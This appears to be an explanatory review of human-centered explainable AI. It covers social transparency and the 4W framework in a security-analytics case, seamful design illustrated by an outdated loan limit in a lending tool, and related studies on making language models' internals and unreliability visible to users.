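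This led to trust. "The AI is immune," one analyst said, while "my neck is on the line". The analysts also said they did not understand how the system worked, so the researchers went to the technical wing.

Under **data**, they learned that the company had originally collected the dataset for compliance and had barely documented how it prepared the data. Under **model**, they found that SecureCorp had bought a closed model from a vendor and could not answer many of the starter questions. Under **explanations**, they found that a separate method generated a reason for each recommendation without access to the model's inner workings.

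Managers, human resources staff and auditors joined in the **values** block, which confirmed that the company held analysts liable for the AI's errors. Their involvement was the turning point because they could change the rules. When the company's leaders learned how little access they had to the model, they renegotiated liability with the vendor to reduce the burden on analysts. The auditors pointed out that the company could update the dataset every year, not every three years as the researchers had understood.

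The researchers took this news back to the analysts. Knowing how recent the data were gave analysts a better idea of when Atlas might miss a new kind of threat, and the liability terms came as a relief. In design sessions, the analysts then adapted the 4W to their own work:

- **Who** showed a colleague's years of experience but no name, to protect privacy.
- **What** gave the decision and whether it had removed the threat.
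- **When** included the date of the last data update.
- **Why** followed a standard template.

The company also changed its training and ran an educational campaign led by analysts, which counts as a palliative in Ackerman's sense. Engagement reached 93% within a month of the new version's release and averaged 94% over the next four months.

### What the staff thought

Ehsan and colleagues followed this with a two-day workshop for 23 people, including engineers, product managers, compliance officers and executives. Participants said the process had shown them where the gap was widest and had improved relations between departments. One engineer admitted that they had thought explainability meant only algorithmic transparency. A vice president was grateful not to have to fill in "yet another new checklist".

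Participants had two main complaints. The framework did not settle who was responsible for each block, and one participant predicted that departments would play "hot potato" with the blocks. Data scientists and developers had also struggled at first to see why anyone else should join a discussion of the model, so participants recommended an early meeting where team leaders would hear what each department stood to gain.

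Participants mainly suggested deciding ownership by asking which group has the most to lose if a block goes wrong. That could backfire, because the analysts at SecureCorp had the most to lose, and their problem was that they were already blamed for a system they did not control. Participants also proposed shared ownership, which seems safer if it includes someone with the authority to change contracts and rules.

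The workshop is good evidence that the process helped departments understand each other, but weaker evidence that the framework works for users, since none of the 23 participants was an analyst. The researchers who designed the framework and ran the project also ran the workshop, which may have discouraged blunt criticism.

### What caused the rise in engagement?

An increase from 2% to 93% is too large to dismiss as noise, and it lasted several months, which makes novelty a less likely explanation. Some part of the project almost certainly worked, but the analysts got the 4W, new liability terms, better information about the data and new training together, and SecureCorp had no comparison group. If people avoid a tool because a colleague lost her job over it, changing who is liable might be enough to bring many of them back. The company could have learned more by introducing the changes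 one at a time, or in some teams before others.

Kuro offers somewhat better evidence for social transparency, because engagement rose after the spreadsheet appeared and before engineers changed the software. Sellers also kept up the spreadsheet even though it meant leaving their normal workflow, which suggests they valued it. But they had recently taken part in interviews and exercises about why they ignored Kuro, and that attention could have affected their behavior.

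More fundamentally, engagement does not measure whether people made better decisions. Ehsan and colleagues do not define the term precisely or report whether sales or security improved. If Atlas's 92% accuracy applies to individual recommendations, about eight in every 100 are wrong. An analyst who accepts all 100, and so makes Julie's mistake about eight times, is just as engaged as one who examines them all and rejects the wrong ones. To tell these analysts apart, the company would need to know how often people follow Atlas when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. Ehsan and colleagues state that the new display "appropriately calibrated" the analysts' trust, but they do not give these figures.

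Under the theory, first-order approximations should have *known* trade-offs, but Ehsan and colleagues did not measure how much time the 4W take, how much privacy they sacrifice or how much they encourage deference to senior colleagues. The researchers took privacy seriously enough to leave out names, though showing years of experience may still encourage deference.

Researchers can measure actionability more directly. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) presents a tool for rating explanations that tell people how to get a different decision from an algorithm. Participants in its studies found explanations most actionable when they gave specific steps. But people can rate advice highly and still not act on it well. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) calls for evaluations that connect the information in an explanation with what users then do. At SecureCorp,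 that might mean checking whether analysts who read about a colleague's false alarm became better at spotting the next one.

### Using the framework elsewhere

Ehsan and colleagues expect the framework to transfer to many settings but not to all. They name three things to consider:

- **Collaboration:** The social wing and the 4W matter more when many people share a system, and less when one person works alone with an AI.
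- **Complexity:** Complicated models or organizations may need more passes through the blocks.
- **Stakes:** A loan decision calls for more care than a music recommendation, and where jobs are at risk, researchers must avoid making any one party feel blamed.

They also acknowledge that the developers and users in their cases belonged to the same organization, which is a serious limit. SecureCorp's leaders could bring auditors, engineers and analysts into one room and change the rules for all of them. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool cannot do this with its supplier, and a person whom a bank's algorithm has turned down has even less power. Atlas's vendor did agree to new terms, but its customer was a large corporation.

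Other researchers have used Ackerman's idea to rethink how they test AI. *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (2023) argues for evaluation methods that are reliable proxies for what people need when they use a model. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) applies the idea to systems that support clinical decisions. It warns that a tool with explanations may not narrow the gap any better than a tool without them, or than the basic reasoning clinicians already use. The Kuro and Atlas cases don't include such comparisons.

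Practitioners can also choose from dozens of other published XAI frameworks. In *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Hughes, Jia and Sujan (2026) extracted 330 design principles from the literature because it was unclear how far they overlapped. The complaints at SalesCorp about new questionnaires therefore seem sensible, and reusing existing documents is one of the framework's strengths.

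In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue more radically that when a second model explains a black box, its explanations are either unfaithful to the original or of unknown faithfulness. Their criticism is aimed at technical XAI and does not cover human-centered approaches, but it applies to Atlas, whose explanations came from a method with no access to the vendor's model. The researchers noted this and added better information around the explanations, but they do not report checking whether the explanations were faithful to the model. Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to test an AI's predictions against real outcomes instead. Atlas's new display could provide some of the data for this, because it records whether each decision removed the threat.

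## Seamful design: showing users where an AI system's assumptions fail

Telling SecureCorp's analysts the age of Atlas's data showed them a mismatch between what the model's makers had assumed and the conditions the analysts worked in, although it did not improve the model. Such a mismatch is called a seam, and seamful design means deliberately choosing which seams to show users and which to hide.

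### From phone signals to AI

Seamful design comes from ubiquitous computing, the study of computers spread through everyday surroundings. Mark Weiser, a researcher at Xerox PARC, wanted tools that people could use without thinking about them. Many designers took this to mean that systems should be seamless, with parts that blend into one. Weiser called that a misleading goal, and in talks in 1994 and 1995 he argued for systems with "beautiful seams".

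*Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing* (Chalmers and MacColl, 2003) recounts Mark Weiser's example of a paint program and a text editor. Seamless integration would force people to use only one of them or to crudely patch pieces together. With a seamful link, someone could brush letters onto the page, use the editor to search for and replace some of them, and then paint a wash of color over the result.

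The standard illustration of seamful design is a map of Wi-Fi coverage. Signal strength varies from place to place, and people who don't know this may expect a perfect connection everywhere. The map lets them choose where to work, even though it doesn't improve the signal. Chalmers's group in Glasgow built one by laying measured signal strength over an aerial photograph, so that people doing field surveys could see where they could reach a shared database.

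Seamful design involves hiding some seams as well as showing others. A mobile phone displays signal strength because the caller can move to improve it. It normally hides the call's handover from one cell to the next because most callers have no use for that information. Chalmers and MacColl therefore treated seamful and seamless design as complementary. Sarah Inman and David Ribes later called this choice "strategic revelation and concealment". *Undoing Seamlessness* (Hengesbach, 2022) then used the phrase in work on data visualization.

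Researchers called for applying seamful design to AI before anyone had worked out how. *Explainability Pitfalls* proposed "seamful explanations" that would reveal what helps understanding and leave out what distracts. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) imagined a diagnostic system that prompts a doctor to look at patients with similar data but different diagnoses. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues supplied a definition and a method in *Seamful XAI* (2022; final version 2024). They define a seam in AI as a mismatch between the assumptions people make when designing and developing a system and the reality in which others use it.

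### Ahmed's fourth loan

Their main example draws on cases that loan officers described. Ahmed, one of a bank's best customers, applies for a loan, and a decision-support tool called Loandao rejects the application. Nadia, a senior loan officer, checks the explanation, which lists the features behind the decision, and finds nothing wrong. She doesn't know that Loandao was last updated in 2020, when an applicant could have only three active loans. A regulatory change in 2021 raised the limit to five, and Ahmed has four.

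A feature-based explanation might correctly report that the number of active loans counted heavily against Ahmed. This would look reasonable to Nadia, since existing debt is a normal reason for caution. But the limit is outdated, and a list of important features shows neither the limit nor when somebody last checked it. Ehsan and colleagues say the seam answers a "why not" question, namely why the AI could not take the new rule into account. If Loandao displayed the mismatch, Nadia could order a manual underwriting review.

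Some technical explanations would also reveal this. If Loandao showed that it would have approved Ahmed with three loans, Nadia would probably notice that it was using the old limit, provided she knew the new one. *Explainability Pitfalls* counts such what-if explanations as seamful. The example is therefore a better argument against lists of features than against algorithmic transparency in general. With a plain note about the rule change, though, Nadia wouldn't have to ask the right what-if question or remember the regulations.

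### From breakdown to warning

Most earlier work on seamful design dealt with seams after a system was in use. Ehsan and colleagues wanted teams to look for them beforehand as well, in three steps.

The team first imagines breakdowns by asking what could go wrong. Loandao, for example, might reject customers who qualify under current rules, and busy loan officers might accept those rejections.

Next, team members ask how they could *cause* the breakdown. This reversal comes from a method of failure analysis that engineers use in high-stakes fields such as nuclear power. The team could make Loandao reject good customers by leaving it alone while the lending rules change. The team then places the cause in one of six stages of the system's life: data collection, model training, model testing, data input, use of the output, or updates and maintenance. Ahmed's problem belongs to the last stage.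 Finally, the team writes the seam as a gap between expectation and reality, in words a loan officer can use. Here it might read: "Expected: Loandao applies the current limit on active loans. Reality: it applies the 2020 limit of three, and the limit is now five."

In the third step, the team shortens the list of seams. It puts a seam on a "reflection card", which the loan officer sees, only if the seam serves at least one of three goals. The team can hide the other seams.

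| Goal | Question for the team | What Nadia could do |
|---|---|---|
| Actionability | Does the seam help the user take informed action on the AI's recommendation? | Send Ahmed's application for manual review |
| Contestability | Does it give the user grounds to say no to the AI? | Cite the 2021 rule when overruling the rejection |
| Appropriation | Does it help the user adapt the output in a way the designers did not plan? | Treat rejections of people with four or five loans as a list of cases to recheck |

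In the robot study, people appropriated explanations whether or not the designers wanted them to. Seamful design treats appropriation as a goal, as Chalmers and MacColl had already suggested for ubiquitous computing. They noted that phone users blame a weak signal when they want to end a call, sometimes even when the signal is strong.

In lending, appropriation may be the riskiest of the three goals, because a bank might treat changing a model's inputs as falsifying an application. One loan officer in the study considered a case where hiding race from the model had made its decisions worse, and said that someone who knew this could "fiddle with the input to produce fairer decisions". Ehsan and colleagues present this as a benefit.

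### What 43 people did with the process

To build the Loandao scenario, Ehsan and colleagues worked with six loan officers, who told them about real mismatches and checked that the example seams were useful. They then recruited 43 people, mostly data scientists, product managers, designers, researchers and specialists in responsible AI. Only five were loan officers. In video sessions averaging 65 minutes, participants watched an introduction, worked through the loan case on a virtual whiteboard and then applied the idea in an interview to a product they knew.

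Participants wrote 85 seams, about two each, and chose to reveal 47. Some concerned the model, such as skewed training data or too much weight on credit scores. Others concerned its use, such as reports from different credit bureaus that may conflict, or a model update that does not guarantee compliance with current policy. Of the 47 revealed seams, 35 belonged to the three deployment stages, including 23 in the most popular stage, the use of the AI's output. Participants chose over-reliance on the AI 17 times, more than any other breakdown.

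The exercise itself partly shaped these counts, because the researchers supplied four sample breakdowns and an example seam for every stage. Their overview of the results also has four breakdowns, so participants may have invented few of their own. But only one of the 43 participants knew about seamful design beforehand, and all of them wrote at least one seam and found a use for the idea in their own field.

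Some of those applications are more persuasive than the loan case. An airline's pricing algorithm went wrong during the pandemic because it relied on pre-Covid data. One participant said that travel agents who knew this would neither have trusted it blindly nor rejected it completely. In another case, cancer doctors in South Asia used a treatment-planning system trained on North American data. They often give fewer, larger doses of radiation because of power cuts and machine failures, which the system's makers had no reason to consider. A product manager described an algorithm for allocating international aid that still discriminated after the team removed race from the data, because it used ZIP codes as a proxy.

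Participants particularly enjoyed plotting failures, which one called "super villain thinking" and which kept them from jumping to solutions before they understood the problem. They also thought the plain wording would help departments work together, since a product manager who foresees a problem in use can tell the data scientist who can prevent it.

Participants found it hardest to phrase seams helpfully, although the expectation-and-reality formula made this easier. They also wanted to know how many decisions each seam affected and what the user should do about it. Many suggested a shared library of seams, and one pointed out that technology companies already keep documents listing their systems' limitations.

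Ehsan and colleagues call their findings formative rather than evaluative. The introductory video had explained why seams are useful, and recruitment favored applicants who gave detailed examples of their work with AI, so the participants' enthusiasm is not surprising. More importantly, the study tested the design process. No loan officer judged applications with and without a reflection card, so nobody knows whether the card improves decisions. *Explainable AI Reloaded*, a later paper by Ehsan and Riedl, overstates the result by citing the study as finding that seamful XAI enhances explainability and user agency, when participants only expected it to. It also describes all 43 participants as "real-world AI users", although most were there as people who build, study or govern AI.

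A useful experiment would include applications that Loandao is right to reject. Even an accurate list of the system's faults on a card could make loan officers overrule good advice as well as bad, much as a stranger's disagreement did in the film-review experiments. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes mixed findings on other attempts to improve reliance, including telling people how accurate or uncertain an AI is.

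### Repair, foresight, overload and disclosure

If the bank knows that the limit is out of date, it should surely update Loandao. Ehsan and colleagues agree that teams should repair what they can, using the list of seams as a list of repairs, and disclose the rest. For example, regulatory constraints may prevent a company from changing a model immediately, so the model lags behind policy for a while. Disclosure is a good answer for a temporary gap like this. But a warning is much cheaper than a repair, and a company could leave the warning up for years, then blame Nadia for any wrongful rejection because the problem was disclosed on the card. SecureCorp's analysts were in a similar position before the company changed its liability terms.

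A more basic difficulty is that designers may never anticipate every seam, which Ehsan and colleagues accept and attribute to Ackerman's sociotechnical gap. They recommend repeating the exercise after release, perhaps quarterly, and argue that finding some seams is better than finding none. One participant compared the process to a car's crumple zone, which doesn't prevent crashes but makes them less deadly.

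In 2020, Loandao's team could have predicted that lending rules would change, but not that the limit would rise to five. They could only have written on a card that the rules might be out of date. For the card to be of much use to Nadia, somebody would have had to revise it in 2021, and a bank that failed to update the model may also fail to update the card.

The filtering step is the main way the process addresses worries about overload. The researchers told participants to treat space on the card as scarce, and one participant praised the process for preventing "seam bloat". The advice is reasonable, but participants had written only roughly two seams each, so they had little to cut. A real team could end up with dozens that all serve one of the three goals. Ehsan and colleagues suggest ranking seams by how many goals they serve, but that doesn't account for how often a seam matters. Participants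 asked for figures on the share of decisions affected, which seem a better basis for ranking, though a company would have to collect them.

The paper has no strong answer to whether companies will admit to flaws. Participants foresaw conflicts between product teams and ethics teams, and suggested that everybody agree on goals before starting, which helps only if they agree to be candid. Ehsan and colleagues also allow teams to prioritize seams by their fit with business goals, which gives a company a respectable reason to hide the embarrassing ones. The "user" throughout is the loan officer, so Ahmed, who has the strongest interest in knowing about the old limit, never sees the card.

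### Explaining models that users cannot inspect

Loandao's makers could at least look up the limit in their own system. *Explainable AI Reloaded* considers large language models, whose users have nothing comparable to look up. It begins with a high-school student, "Nadeem", asking in 2023 whether ChatGPT could help with his homework. Ehsan, a relative, tested ChatGPT by asking it to summarize a paper he had co-written. ChatGPT invented the authors' names and the publication details. It also added a cultural dimension to the paper's framework, which had only social and technical ones, and Ehsan almost missed the mistake.

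Ehsan and Riedl argue that opening the black box would not have helped Nadeem. Companies run these models on their own servers and do not let users inspect them, and even with full access, most people could not make sense of billions of raw numbers. Ehsan and Riedl ask how knowing what activates "neuron #2142" would have helped him with his homework.

Ehsan and Riedl suggest three alternatives. The first is social transparency, which needs no access to the model. The second is to work "around the edges" of the model by testing how it responds. For example, a tool could break a question into smaller ones that the user can check more easily, which also gives a model that lacks the information to answer more chances to make a mistake. They cite evidence that such questions help people judge whether to trust an answer. The third is seamful design.

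The argument about seams is the least developed of the three. Its examples come from conventional systems, such as a model trained on North American data and used in South Asia. One could write a seam for Nadeem: "Expected: students check the summary against the paper. Reality: they use the summary because they have no time to read the paper." This is true but much less useful than Nadia's card, where the outdated loan limit identifies the applicants whose rejections need a second look. A general warning about invented facts applies to every sentence ChatGPT writes, so it doesn't help Nadeem find the wrong ones.

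### Seams in generative AI

There is now some evidence that ordinary users can make sense of a model's internals. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a browser tool that lets people without AI training experiment on open-weight models with up to 405 billion parameters. The paper applies the idea of a seam to the chat window, which presents a reply as one finished block even though the model makes a prediction at every position in the text and runs again for each new word or word fragment.

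PatchLens shows the words closest to the model's internal state at each layer. Users can also drag a state from one prompt into another. After the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model normally continues with "Rome". If the user copies in the right piece of its internal state from the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the model continues with "Paris". This shows that the copied state contained information that affects the answer.

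Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 61 non-experts to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, a popular tool that teaches how language models are built. PatchLens users answered an average of 7.44 of 13 test questions correctly, compared with 8.66 in the other group. The difference was statistically inconclusive, but there was no sign that PatchLens taught more. PatchLens users found the work slightly less demanding, with a median rating of 7 out of 10 compared with 8. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users, though the PatchLens tutorial encouraged this.

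So people without AI training can work with a model's internals if somebody translates them into words. This is consistent with Ehsan and Riedl's complaint, which was about raw numbers without a visualization or summary. Their question about Nadeem's homework is harder to answer, because the experiment did not test whether PatchLens users became better at catching a chatbot's mistakes. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) comes closer to answering it, and reports that showing people a model's neural activations during a long conversation makes them better calibrated to drift in its behavior.

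Designers can also expose a language model's unreliability without looking inside it. When a chatbot gives one answer, users can't see that it might have answered differently on another try. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed participants either one response or ten, and studied the effects on trust, reliance and the tendency to see the model as human. The approach is similar to seamful design, though they don't use the term. It could help Nadeem more than a general warning would, because if ten summaries named ten different sets of authors, he would know what to check. Reading ten answers is tiring, so in one version the researchers highlighted what the responses had in common.

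Other designers use seams to give people more control over what an AI makes. *Seamful AI for Creative Software Engineering*, by researchers at Google, argues that programming tools designed for productivity may not support creativity, and proposes seamful design as a way to support creativity. Gelosi's 2026 position paper, *Seams as Trace Infrastructure*, describes software that designs shelves around the outlines of a person's belongings. The software uses search and growth algorithms rather than a language model, and Gelosi uses "seam" to mean a point where one stage passes its result to the next.

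Five people used the shelf software in a twelve-week study. One wanted to know why the software made such large compartments for her collection of thin bones. After seeing a diagnostic view of the buffer the software left around each object, she trimmed the outlines to shrink the compartments. Once the shelf was built, one compartment turned out to be too tight, so she swapped two of the bones. She could see within weeks whether her change had worked, whereas a loan officer who overrules Loandao may wait years to learn whether the customer repays.
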